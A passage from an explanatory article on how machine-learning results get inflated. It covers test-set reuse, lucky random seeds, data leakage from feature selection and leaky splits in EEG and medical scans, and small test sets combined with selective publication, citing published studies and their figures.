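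Recht and colleagues attribute the drops mainly to distribution shift, and an experiment on ImageNet supports this. They asked paid online workers to mark the candidate photographs that showed a given object, then built three test sets from the same pool based on how many workers had selected each image. The first set matched the selection rates of the original ImageNet images, and average accuracy on it was 11.8 points lower than on the original set. On the second, which used images that at least 70% of the workers had selected, accuracy was 3.2 points lower. On the third, which used the most frequently selected images, it was 2.1 points higher. All three sets had correct labels and the models were the same, so changing the selection method was enough to move accuracy by 14 points.

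*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) argues that the matched set was also harder than Recht and colleagues intended. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the selection rates were noisy, and some of the many unclear photographs in the pool got a high rate by luck and entered the new test set. When Engstrom and colleagues remeasured the rates with 40 workers per image, the average was 80.7% for the new images and 85.2% for the originals. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Test-tuning could account for part of that remainder, but so could any other difference between the two sets of images.

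Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their argument does not rule out the possibility that reusing the test set inflated every model's score by the same amount, since the later models would still have kept their lead. Detecting that would take new test examples drawn at random from exactly the same source as the old ones.

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, usually splits each test set at random into a public part, on which competitors see their scores throughout the competition, and a private part, which decides the winner. Roelofs et al. (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, whose entries used many kinds of model besides deep networks. They found little sign of adaptive overfitting. Even among the highest-scoring entries, the effect was typically less than one percentage point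 of accuracy.

The exceptions matter more to someone with little data. Two competitions with large gaps between the scores had small test sets, one with 400 public and 100 private examples and the other with 209 of each. In a third, on brain recordings from seven people, the organisers divided the data by person, so the public and private parts were not random samples of the same data. Roelofs and colleagues could list sizes for 32 competitions scored by accuracy. Only eight of these had fewer than 1,000 public test examples, so the reassuring result comes mostly from larger test sets.

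These findings surprised many researchers. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) also calls them surprising and points out that public rankings predicted private ones well even with thousands of competing teams. Recht and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Researchers may learn too little from each test score to exploit it. The networks they try also all train well on the same images and tend to make similar mistakes, which leaves few chances to pick one that merely suits the test set. ImageNet's 1,000 classes may help too. Schneider and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a reused test set is harder to overfit when there are many classes.

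### Searching for a lucky seed

A researcher can tune on the test set just by trying different random seeds and keeping the best result. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The worst seed reached 89.01% and the best 90.83%. Picard notes that many people in computer vision would accept a difference of that size as a real improvement.

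The best seed scored no higher than chance would predict. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 10,000 should score 90.9%, about 3.9 standard deviations above the average. Scores still varied after longer training, ranging from 90.14% to 91.41% across 500 seeds trained for twice as long. For three pretrained networks fine-tuned on ImageNet with 50 seeds each, the best and worst runs differed by about half a percentage point. The experiment did not test the winning seeds on further images, so it does not establish Picard's conclusion that some seeds are intrinsically better than others.

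Few people try 10,000 seeds on purpose, but Picard worries that researchers search over seeds unintentionally. Any small change to a network also changes how its random numbers affect training, so someone who tries 50 harmless modifications and keeps the best has effectively tried 50 seeds. Reviewers can add to this selection if they favour the highest scores among thousands of submitted papers.

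The random seed affects accuracy more on small datasets. The best of five runs is expected to score about 1.2 standard deviations above the average run. That is 0.3 points for Picard's network and about 3 points for BERT on RTE, where Mosbach and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 2.7 points even with their improved training recipe. Some of that advantage may be real, since some runs do produce better models.

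Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, recommends optimising the seed like any other hyperparameter. This is safe only if the seed is chosen using validation data. Bethard examined 85 papers on language processing and found that more than half used seeds in risky ways, such as fixing a single seed for replicability. Others can then reproduce the score, but it may be higher than the model would typically get with other seeds.

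Seeds explain only part of the gain from tuning on the test set. Fregonara and colleagues treated the seed as a hyperparameter and estimated how much each hyperparameter contributed to the size of the gain. The seed's share was 16% to 28%, depending on the dataset, and the learning rate's was 24% to 32%.

### Leaderboards with public test labels

Online leaderboards give researchers a reason to tune on the test set, and some also publish the test labels. Therapeutics Data Commons runs 22 leaderboards for models that predict how the body handles a drug or whether the drug is toxic. In *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026) deliberately cheated on all 22 to see how much it would help. Their models were gradient-boosted decision trees rather than deep networks.

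They first chose the input features and hyperparameters by cross-validation on the training data, then made both choices again using the test data. The models tuned on the training data reached the top three on two leaderboards, and those tuned on the test data did so on ten. The table shows four of the 22 leaderboards.

| Property | Measure | Honest score | Test-tuned score | Honest rank | Test-tuned rank |
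|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver injury | AUC | 0.860 | 0.942 | 16 | 2 |
| Mutations (Ames test) | AUC | 0.842 | 0.872 | 10 | 1 |
| Intestinal absorption | AUC | 0.994 | 0.995 | 1 | 1 |
| Solubility in fat | Average error (lower is better) | 0.511 | 0.511 | 5 | 5 |

Tuning was unequal here, so the changes in rank agree with those of Fregonara and colleagues, who found that one model overtook another in 18 of 40 cases. The gain for liver injury is much larger than any of theirs, though AUC and accuracy are not directly comparable. Koleiev and colleagues also used the test data to choose the features, which gave them many more ways to fit that data.

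Koleiev and colleagues found the same fault in two real entries. A mistaken function call had mixed test compounds into the developer's tuning data. After correction, one entry fell from first place to third and the other from second to eighth. But test-tuning does not explain every high rank. The MapLight model, which used the same input features for every task, was in the top three on 17 of the 22 leaderboards, more often than the deliberately test-tuned models.

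Koleiev and colleagues recommend keeping test sets hidden and having researchers submit their models instead of their scores. A leaderboard for Tox21, a collection of toxicity data, already works partly this way. According to *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery* (2025), it sends 647 test compounds to each submitted model and calculates the scores itself, so every model is scored on the same examples with the same formula. But researchers can still tune on the test set if they already have the labels, or if they can submit many versions and keep the best.

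### Test-set size and the number of trials

Fregonara and colleagues also scored their CIFAR-10 networks on Recht and colleagues' new test set, which has only 2,000 images, and this allows a direct check on the effect of test-set size. On the new images, the configurations chosen on the validation images averaged 86.16% and those chosen on the 11,040 original test images averaged 86.12%, so the earlier gain of 0.12 points from choosing on the original test images disappeared. Choosing on the new images gave 86.55%, a gain of 0.39 points over choosing on the validation images. That is just over three times the gain on the larger set, and the standard error is also about three times as large. A little of the gain could be real, because some configurations may suit the harder images better.

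Across the five datasets, the average gain from 30 configurations was between 0.5 and 0.95 standard errors. The best-of-$T$ calculation, which assumes equally good, independent configurations, gives 2.04 standard errors. The rough estimates of inflation below are in percentage points. They assume a model with 80% accuracy and use the measured range, increased for longer searches in line with that calculation.

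| Test examples | 30 configurations | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0–3.8 | 2.5–4.7 | 3.2–6.0 |
| 500 | 0.9–1.7 | 1.1–2.1 | 1.4–2.7 |
| 2,000 | 0.4–0.8 | 0.5–1.0 | 0.7–1.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.2–0.5 | 0.3–0.6 |

As with validation scores, the number of examples matters much more than the number of configurations. The top row is the least certain, because none of the experiments had so few test examples. Its figures may be too low, since real differences between configurations matter less when the scores are noisier. But they are consistent with the result for the small neural network in Schneider and colleagues' analysis, where the winning score was 4.8 points too high after a search of 500 configurations with 100 validation examples. Searches that also choose input features, or that learn from earlier test scores, can inflate the winning score by more than any of these figures.

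If a user's accuracy is 15 points below the published figure and the paper used 10,000 test images, tuning on the test set is very unlikely to be the main cause. If the paper used 100 test examples, a long search for the best test score could account for 3 to 6 of those points.

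## How feature selection and other leakage inflate results

Tuning hyperparameters on the test set usually means choosing among a few dozen or a few hundred configurations. Using the test labels to select input features offers far more choices, because a medical dataset may have thousands of measurements for each of only 50 patients. This can inflate accuracy enough to make a model that has learned nothing look almost perfect.

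### Near-perfect scores from random numbers

If a dataset has 50 cases, split evenly between two classes, and each case has 5,000 features that are random numbers, no model can be expected to score above 50% on new cases. Course slides from the University of Michigan use a dataset of this size to teach the right and wrong ways to cross-validate.

Over 50 cases, the correlation between a random feature and the label has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{49}$, or 0.14. Among 5,000 such features, the strongest correlation, positive or negative, is typically about 0.5 in size. The table gives the typical strongest correlation for other sizes.

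| Cases | 50 random features | 500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 200 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

As in a search over configurations, the number of cases matters more than the number of candidates.

Suppose a feature has a correlation of $r$ with the label, and a classifier draws its line halfway between the two class averages. It then gets a share

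$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)$$

of the cases right, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal number falls below $z$. With $r = 0.5$, that is 72%. The ten strongest features have correlations of about 0.45 each. If a classifier adds them up, the differences between the classes accumulate while the random variation partly cancels, and accuracy rises to about $\Phi(\sqrt{10} \times 0.50)$, or 94%.

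Splitting the 50 cases into training and test sets at this stage is too late. The test cases contributed to the correlations, so the correlations hold in them too. A classifier trained only on the other cases will therefore still get over 90% of the test cases right, but it will get 50% of new cases right.

Stanford University's *K-fold cross-validation* gives a more realistic example, with 200 people who do or do not have cancer and measurements of 1,000 genes for each. The wrong order of steps is:

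1. Pick the 20 genes that differ most between the two groups, using all 200 people.
2. Divide the people into ten parts.
3. Train a classifier on nine parts with those 20 genes and score it on the tenth. Repeat this for each part.

The right order is:

1. Divide the people into ten parts.
2. Pick 20 genes using only nine of the parts.
3. Train on the same nine parts with those genes and score on the tenth.
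4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each part, picking the genes afresh every time.

Selecting genes after splitting the data, which is the correct order, may produce a different list in each round, so the score describes the whole procedure and not one fixed list. Nested cross-validation treats hyperparameters the same way.

### Cancer genes and simulated noise

By 2002, several research groups had reported that two or three genes were enough to classify tumour samples with little or no error. *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) showed that much of this success came from selecting the genes using all the samples, including those used for testing. It used two well-known datasets, one with 62 colon samples and 2,000 genes and the other with 72 leukaemia samples and 7,129 genes.

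With a simple linear classifier and three genes selected using all the samples, cross-validation gave an error of 6.5% on the colon data and zero on the leukaemia data. When Ambroise and McLachlan selected the genes anew within each round of cross-validation, the errors were about 15% for colon and 5% for leukaemia. They also tested a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest gap between two classes. They selected genes and trained it on half the colon samples, then tested it on the other half, and repeated this 50 times. The average error was never below 17.5%, however many genes they kept.

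The genes carried real information, so the inflation was 5 to 9 points rather than the 40 or more possible with pure noise. It also depended on a few difficult samples. When Ambroise and McLachlan removed six colon samples with doubtful labels, the bias of the support vector machine almost vanished. Four years later, *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques for classification* (2006) still found the mistake in a fairly large number of publications.

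In *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019) separated the effect of feature selection from that of tuning to learn why small autism studies reported higher accuracies than large ones. They used random data with 50 features and 20 to 1,000 cases, so an unbiased accuracy estimate would be 50%. They tested two models, neither of them a deep network. One was a support vector machine combined with a procedure that repeatedly drops the least useful feature. The other was logistic regression, a linear classifier, on the ten features whose averages differed most between the classes.

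| Steps that used all the cases | Support vector machine | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Feature selection and tuning | Well above 50%, even with 1,000 cases | Well above 50%, even with 1,000 cases |
| Feature selection only | Above 50% at every dataset size | Above 50% at every dataset size |
| Tuning only | Above 50% at 56% of the sizes | Above 50% at 2% of the sizes |
| Neither | About 50% | About 50% |

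Feature selection probably inflated accuracy more than tuning did because it chose among far more options. There are about 10 billion ways to pick 10 features out of 50, whereas the tuning compared 49 configurations of the support vector machine and 20 of logistic regression. Vabalas and colleagues caution that tuning could matter more in studies that rely less on feature selection. A larger tuning grid increased bias for the support vector machine but not for logistic regression.

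They then made 10 of the 50 features informative. Without leakage, the support vector machine's accuracy rose with the number of cases and levelled off at about 77% with 700 cases. When selection and tuning used all the cases, the model often scored 100% with fewer than 60 cases. More data improved the model but reduced the bias by more, so the measured accuracy did not show the usual rise. Someone who reads such results as a learning curve could conclude that a small dataset is enough.

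### When a network recognises the person

Deep networks usually learn features from raw data, so nobody has to select features beforehand. With these networks, leakage more often comes from a split that puts closely related examples in both the training and test sets.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Many researchers have trained models to detect schizophrenia from EEG, and accuracies of 95% or more are common. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, checked 95 papers on this task for leakage. They found leakage from the split in 41 and from feature selection in 34, including 14 with both. The papers contained 119 evaluations. The median best accuracy was 97% for the 74 evaluations with leakage and 86% for the 25 without. The other 20 were not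 described fully enough to tell whether they had leakage.

These evaluations used different data and models, so leakage may not explain all of the 11-point difference. However, six of the papers reported results for both kinds of split on the same data. Their average accuracy fell from 99% with the leaky split to 88% with the proper one.

The leaky split arises when researchers cut each recording into short segments to get more training examples. One public dataset, RepOD, has recordings from 14 patients and 14 healthy people. Cutting them into five-second segments gives 144 segments per person and 4,032 in all. Splitting the segments at random puts well over 100 from each person in the training set and the rest in the test set.

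Segments from one person resemble each other because everyone's EEG has stable individual traits. Racz and Csukly found that segments lay clearly closer to their own person's average than to their group's average in all three datasets they used. On a two-dimensional map, each person's segments formed a tight cluster, but patients and healthy people did not separate clearly. A network can therefore learn to recognise the 28 people and memorise which of them are patients. If it learned nothing else, it could score close to 100% on further segments from the same people and 50% on anyone new.

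Racz and Csukly measured the effect by training the same three models with both kinds of split. They fine-tuned ResNet-18, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet photographs, on images of the signal's frequencies. They also trained boosted decision trees on hand-designed features. The third model was REVE, an EEG foundation model (a large network pretrained on a broad collection of recordings, here over 60,000 hours). They left REVE unchanged and trained a linear support vector machine on its outputs. The table gives the accuracy in percent, first when they split by segment and then by person.

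| Dataset | People | Convolutional network | Boosted trees | REVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSU (adolescents) | 84 | 85.32 → 81.30 | 95.43 → 82.27 | 96.43 → 83.47 |
| RepOD | 28 | 86.33 → 58.06 | 97.47 → 64.73 | 98.26 → 73.07 |
| SU-SZ | 77 | 80.45 → 67.66 | 94.42 → 64.91 | 88.80 → 59.36 |
| Average drop | | 15.03 | 25.13 | 22.53 |

Pretraining on a huge collection of recordings did not protect REVE against leakage. Its outputs describe each person so well that even a linear classifier can exploit them. The convolutional network's score fell most on RepOD, which has the fewest people and the most segments from each. Its 4-point drop on MSU could be due to chance.

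The scores without leakage are rough estimates. RepOD has only 28 people, and more segments from the same people add little information about new people, so the 58% score has a standard error of roughly 9 points. Racz and Csukly also did not tune the models, which might have raised these scores. Neither problem could plausibly explain drops of 25 to 33 points on the same recordings.

If a paper reported the 86% on RepOD, a reader who trained the same network on the same recordings but split them by person would get an accuracy 28 points lower, and the whole difference would be inflation. A reader who reused the paper's code, including the faulty split, would reproduce the 86% and discover the problem only when the network was used on new patients.

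Racz and Csukly also measured the effect of leaky feature selection. They averaged each person's features into a single row, which rules out leakage from the split, and trained a support vector machine on ten of the 384 or 456 features. Choosing those ten using everyone's data, including the test set, raised accuracy by 10.2, 7.4 and 8.6 points on the three datasets, or 8.72 on average. The effect was negligible for the boosted trees, which kept the better half of the features, because keeping half leaves much less room for lucky choices than keeping ten.

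Medical scans can leak between training and test sets in the same way as EEG segments. Optical coherence tomography uses light to scan a block of tissue as a stack of thin slices, and neighbouring slices look nearly identical. Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022), in *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, trained a convolutional network on such slices. On eye scans of 45 people, its accuracy was 89.9% when they split the slices at random and 60.3% when they kept each person's slices on the same side of the split. On breast tissue, the figures were 97.8% and 93.5%. The gap was smaller because breast cancer was easier to recognise, which left less room for leakage to raise accuracy.

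Leakage can also come with the dataset, so researchers who use the files as supplied can inflate their scores without making a mistake in their own code. Tampu and colleagues examined a collection of eye scans that had been downloaded more than 14,500 times. An earlier version was already split into training and test sets, with a 92% overlap between them. The network scored 91.1% on that split and 66.9% when the researchers split the same images by person.

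### What decides the size of the effect

Leaky feature selection sometimes makes little difference. Cangas Caiza (2026), in *A leakage-controlled multi-compartment benchmark of fluid biomarkers for predicting mild cognitive impairment*, used logistic regression to predict which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's dementia. One feature set was about 7,000 spinal fluid proteins. Selecting proteins using the full dataset gave an AUC of 0.773, and selecting them using only the training data in each split gave 0.737, a difference of 0.036. The benchmark's final leak-free AUC for these proteins is 0.758, so the two leak-free estimates themselves differ by 0.021.

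That final figure comes from 417 people. With that many cases, the strongest chance correlation among 7,000 unrelated proteins would be about 0.19, compared with about 0.5 in the example with 50 cases. Levels of real proteins also tend to rise and fall together, so there are fewer independent chances for a strong correlation to arise by luck. And if some proteins do predict dementia, either order of steps will often pick the same ones.

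*Which Leakage Types Matter?* measured the effect on many ordinary tabular datasets, again with simple models. On 72 datasets with fewer features than cases, selecting features before splitting the data raised AUC by only 0.1 points on average (one point is 0.01). On 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten cases, it raised AUC by 1.8 points. The largest effects, up to 10 points, came from datasets with about as many features as cases.

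The inflation also depends on the classifier and the dataset. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) added at least 150 random features to each of eight datasets and kept the 25 features that looked best. Selecting them before the split raised the AUC by 1.93 points on average. The rise was about 2.5 points for logistic regression and for a nearest-neighbour classifier, but only 0.74 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can ignore useless features on its own. The rise was about 5 points on a dataset of 150 iris flowers and negligible on one of 569 breast tumours.

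Inflation is therefore likely to be greatest when a study has few cases, many candidate features, a short list of selected features and a weak real signal. All four are common in early medical research. The 8.72-point inflation in the EEG study occurred with 28 to 84 people and about 400 features, of which the model kept ten.

### Duplicates, oversampling and scaling

Test information can leak into training in several other ways, some of them almost harmless. The table compares average inflation, in AUC points, in two benchmarks of simple models on tabular data.

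| Mistake | Sharma | *Which Leakage Types Matter?* |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling features with all rows | −0.01 | 0.0 |
| Filling gaps with the medians of all rows | −0.11 | Not tested |
| Target encoding with all rows | 2.42 | 2.1 |
| Copies of test cases in the training data | 1.52 | 1.3–2.6 (flexible models) |
| Oversampling before the split | Not tested | 24.7 with 50 rows, 10.9 with 500, 6.9 with 2,000 |

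Scaling subtracts each feature's average and divides by its standard deviation. Computing these values with the test rows included is a textbook mistake, but it should have little effect because it uses no labels and a few extra rows barely change an average. In the *EasyClassifier* tests, preparing the data with all rows added little to the overstatement.

Oversampling before splitting the data inflates results far more. Oversampling copies cases from the rarer class until the classes are balanced, so copies of one case end up in both the training and test sets, and the model can classify the test copies by memorizing the training ones. A popular variant called SMOTE blends similar cases instead of copying them, but it inflated scores just as much. The inflation is greatest in small datasets, where the copies make up more of the training data.

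Exact duplicates in the original data have a similar effect. In Sharma's test, copying a fifth of the test cases into the training data added 2.55 points for random forests but only 0.65 for logistic regression, which cannot easily memorise single cases. Neither benchmark included deep networks, but they are probably among the more vulnerable models because they can memorise an entire training set. The near-duplicates in CIFAR-10 had only a small effect because there are few of them.

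Target encoding replaces a category, such as the name of a hospital, with the average label of the cases in it. If this average includes the test cases, each test case's encoded value is partly based on its own label. In a category with $c$ cases, a case's own label makes up about $1/c$ of the average. Sharma used categories unrelated to the label and found an inflation of 5.87 points with about two cases per category, but only 0.61 points with fifty.

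A feature can also reveal the label. A record of a drug that doctors prescribe only after a diagnosis would predict that diagnosis very well, but new patients who still need the diagnosis wouldn't have that record. No way of splitting the data removes this kind of leakage. When data changes over time, a random split also lets the model train on events that happened after the ones it is tested on. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* reports an average effect of 2.3 points from this across 14 datasets with genuine dates.

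### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews that had found leakage in a total of 294 published papers in 17 fields. The latest count on their Princeton University web page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, is 648 papers in 30 fields, as of May 2024. Many of the affected papers used models much simpler than deep networks.

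Some of the reviews found leakage in most of the papers they checked. In clinical epidemiology, 48 of 71 papers selected features using the training and test data together, and in genomics 23 of 41 did so. In law, 156 of 171 papers had some form of leakage, such as using features that would not have been available before the verdict.

The total of 648 covers only papers that someone examined, so it does not show what share of all research is affected. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that it is a vast underestimate. They suspect that medical fields dominate the list because medical researchers look harder for errors. Leakage also appears to be widespread in program code. *Data leakage detection in machine learning code* (Alturayeif and Hassine, 2025) cites an automated check that found leakage in about 30% of more than 100,000 public notebooks,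 which are documents that combine code with its results.

Leakage can also change which method appears to be best. Kapoor and Narayanan reran the analyses in four political science papers that reported complex models predicting civil wars better than logistic regression. Three of the papers had filled in missing values incorrectly, and the fourth used features that stood in for the outcome. After correction, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression in any of the four. Filling in missing values was harmless in Sharma's benchmark, which used only medians. A method that predicts each missing value from the other columns can leak much more information, especially if the label is one of those columns.

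## Small test sets, selective publication and unfamiliar data

In medical research, smaller studies often report higher accuracies than larger ones, even though models usually improve with more data. Vabalas and colleagues surveyed 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic people from others. The median study had 80 participants. The correlation between the logarithm of a study's size and its reported accuracy was −0.70, so size accounted statistically for about half of the variation in accuracy ($0.70^2 = 0.49$). Among the 41 brain-imaging studies, the correlation was −0.64. The most common classifier in the survey was the support vector machine, not a deep network.

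The pattern also appears outside autism research. Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, cite correlations between −0.32 and −0.43 for schizophrenia, depression and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. Leakage is one possible cause, since it inflated the results of small studies the most in Vabalas and colleagues' simulations. But chance and selective publication can also produce the pattern, even when every study is done correctly.

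### Chance on a small test set

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 61%. The standard error of its measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.61 \times 0.39}{20}} = 10.9 \text{ points}$$

on 20 test cases and 4.9 points on 100. The model has a 28% chance of scoring 70% or more on 20 cases, but only a 4% chance on 100.

Flint and colleagues tested this by using brain anatomy to distinguish people with major depression from healthy people. Small studies had reported accuracies of 80% or more, but in a 2018 competition, 49 teams reached only 60% to 65% on a large test set. Flint and colleagues used brain scans of 1,868 people from the competition data, half of them with depression. On this full dataset, a linear support vector machine was 61% accurate.

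They then imitated many small studies by drawing 1,000 random samples of each size from 4 to 150 people. They scored a model on each sample with leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains the model on everyone but one person, tests it on that person, and repeats this for each person.

Two further experiments separated the effects of training-set and test-set size. In one, the researchers trained models on small samples but tested them all on 300 people. In the other, they trained a single model on 1,254 people and tested it on small samples drawn from 300 others. The table gives accuracies in percent.

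| Experiment | Size of the small sample | Lowest and highest accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sample for training and testing | 20 | 10–95 | 15 |
| Small sample for training and testing | 100 | 35–81 | 6 |
| Small training set, 300 test people | 20 | 32–69 | 7.1 |
| Small training set, 300 test people | 100 | 51–70 | 3.0 |
| Small test set, one model | 20 | 35–95 | 10 |
| Small test set, one model | 100 | 51–79 | 4 |

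No model scored above 70% when tested on 300 people, however few people it had been trained on. When the same model was tested repeatedly on groups of 20 people, its scores ranged from 35% to 95%. The very high scores therefore came from small test sets. They were also rare, since 95% was the best of 1,000 results, and very low scores were just as possible.

In the last experiment, 30% of the test sets of 20 people gave an accuracy of 70% or more, close to the 28% calculated above. For test sets of 100 people, the share was 13%, well above the calculated 4%. These test sets came from 300 people who may have been easier to classify than average.

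The effect of test-set size also applies to deep networks, because it depends only on counting right and wrong answers. Flint and colleagues saw the same pattern with 48 other versions of the analysis, none of which used deep networks, and with a dummy classifier that ignored the scans.

Their result on training size may not apply to networks. The support vector machine stopped improving once it was trained on about 30 people, probably because it was learning a simple rule. Networks often keep improving with much larger training sets, although Flint and colleagues note that deep networks trained on about 1,000 people did no better than simple models in the competition.

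### When only the high scores appear

Chance errors would cancel out across a field if every study were published. But if many teams test models with a true accuracy of 61%, and only results of 70% or more are published, every published result will be at least nine percentage points too high.

| Test cases | Standard error | Studies that reach 70% | Their average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.9 points | 28% | 74% |
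| 50 | 6.9 points | 12% | 72% |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 4% | 71% |

A study with 1,000 test cases would almost never reach 70% accuracy. If a journal publishes the study anyway because of its size, the reported accuracy will be about 61%. A plot of the published results would then show accuracy falling from 74% to 61% as studies grow, even though all the models are equally good and every team reported its result honestly.

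Most unimpressive results in clinical research stay unpublished because researchers don't submit them, as Mendelson, Zuluaga and colleagues (2016) point out in *Selection bias in the reported performances of AD classification pipelines*. They expect the same in research on classifying Alzheimer's disease. Journals add to the pressure to withhold such results by favouring novelty and record scores. *Machine learning for medical imaging* notes that a comparison of 179 classifiers on 121 datasets found no statistically significant differences between the best methods.

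A team can also create the pattern by trying many methods and publishing the best. Mendelson and colleagues simulated this with 264 combinations of brain measurements and classifiers, none of which used a deep network. They repeatedly drew two separate groups of people, ranked the methods by cross-validation in one group, and checked the ranking in the other. One task was to predict which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease within two years.

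On that task, the winning method appeared more accurate with 50 people than with 160, although the methods chosen with more people were actually better. With 160 people, the best and worst methods differed by about 16 points in the group used for ranking but only about 6 in the other group. As with leakage, more data reduced the inflation in apparent accuracy by more than it improved the chosen method.

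Mendelson and colleagues then looked for the pattern in published results that used only structural brain scans. Accuracy tended to fall as study size increased, both in 55 results on detecting Alzheimer's disease and in 15 on predicting it. Only the correlation for detection was statistically significant, and they call the evidence tentative.

### Error bars in cross-validation

Cross-validation tests the model on every case, but 100 people still provide less information than 1,000. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) examined how far cross-validated accuracies differ from true accuracy in brain imaging. With about 100 cases, the score had roughly a 5% chance of being more than 10 points too high and the same chance of being more than 10 points too low. If the predictions were independent and each had a 75% chance of being correct, these limits would be 7 points. The actual limits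 are wider partly because a different sample also trains a different model, and because brain scans are often correlated with one another.

The median sample size across 642 brain-imaging studies that Varoquaux collected was 89 cases. Many researchers estimate the uncertainty in a model's score from how much it varies between cross-validation folds, but this underestimates the uncertainty because the folds share most of their training data. In Varoquaux's simulations with a linear support vector machine, these error bars were at best 0.7 times as wide as they should have been.

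Wide error bars also make it more likely that researchers who try many analyses will find one with a high score by chance. Varoquaux scrambled the labels of one person's brain scans so that the expected accuracy was 50%, then ran almost 50 standard analyses on them. The scores ranged from 44% to 52% with all 12 scanning sessions, but the highest was 71% with only four.

Teams in the 2014 CADDementia challenge overestimated the accuracy of all 29 entries, by almost 20 points on average, Mendelson and colleagues report. The task was to classify brain scans as Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment or healthy. Teams received 30 labelled scans, and most also trained on other collections. The organisers then tested the entries on 354 scans whose labels the teams did not have. One entry's accuracy fell from 80% on the 30 scans to 32% on the test scans, about the level of guessing. The best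 entry reached 63% on the test scans.

Chance alone cannot easily explain such a gap. An accuracy near 50% measured on 30 scans has a standard error of about 9 points. Because the teams used the same 30 scans, an unusually easy set could have raised all the estimates together, but 20 points is more than two standard errors. Several teams also used these scans to choose settings, which inflates the score. Mendelson and colleagues add that teams in a challenge may be less careful about their own estimates than researchers publishing a study, because they know an independent test will follow. None of the challenge entries was a deep network.

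### Correcting the published record

Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2025), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, tried to work back from inflated results to the true learning curve. Their model of the accuracy that a team measures with $n$ cases is

$$y_n = A + \alpha n^{\beta} + w_n,$$

where $A$ is the accuracy with unlimited data, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are negative, so the first two terms form an ordinary rising learning curve. The last term, $w_n$, is a normally distributed error. Its mean is $\zeta/\sqrt{n}$, which represents the inflation from repeatedly using the same test cases, and its standard deviation is $c/\sqrt{n}$. The team publishes only if $y_n$ reaches a threshold $\gamma_n$, which is lower for larger studies. If $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$ are the mean and standard deviation of $y_n$, the average published accuracy is

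$$\mu_n + \sigma_n\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{1-\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\gamma_n - \mu_n}{\sigma_n},$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$, as before, is the area to the left of a point.

The next table uses the values from one of their simulations: $A = 0.78$, $\alpha = -1.24$, $\beta = -0.76$, $\zeta = 0.45$ and $c = 0.50$. The assumed publication threshold is 80% for studies of 20 and 100 cases, and studies of 1,000 cases have no threshold.

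| Cases | True accuracy | Average measured accuracy | Average published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 65% | 75% | 87% |
| 100 | 74% | 79% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 79% | 79% |

The true accuracy rises by 12 points, while the published accuracy falls by 8. In this example, reusing the test cases flattens the curve, and selective publication makes it slope downwards.

To recover the true curve, Saidi and colleagues searched for the values that best reproduce both the average and the spread of the published results. The method worked well on simulated studies, including some where they deliberately selected features before splitting the data. They then applied it to published brain-scan studies and compared the estimated limit $A$ with later, larger studies.

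| Disorder | Estimated limit, with 95% interval | Accuracy in a later study | Its sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96) | 91% | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81) | 80% | 1,100 |
| Autism | 87% (80–93) | 75% | 1,026 |

Two of the three later results fall within the interval. For autism, the estimate was 12 points higher than the later result. Saidi and colleagues suggest that the larger study's model could still be improved. They also acknowledge that their own model does not cover every kind of leakage, so the correction may have been too small. The method assumes a fixed threshold for publication, but real decisions are less strict, and the researchers excluded some of the lowest published results as outliers to make the data fit. The method gives a rough idea of what a field has achieved, but it can't correct the score of an individual paper.

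### Other reasons why larger studies score lower

Large and small studies differ in more than size. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) reviewed 264 studies that used voice recordings, brain scans, handwriting and other data to detect Parkinson's disease, some with deep networks and others with simpler models. In the 209 studies that gave the necessary figures, accuracy fell only weakly as sample size grew (rank correlation −0.22). The correlation was −0.39 for studies of electrical brain activity, but +0.18 for brain imaging.

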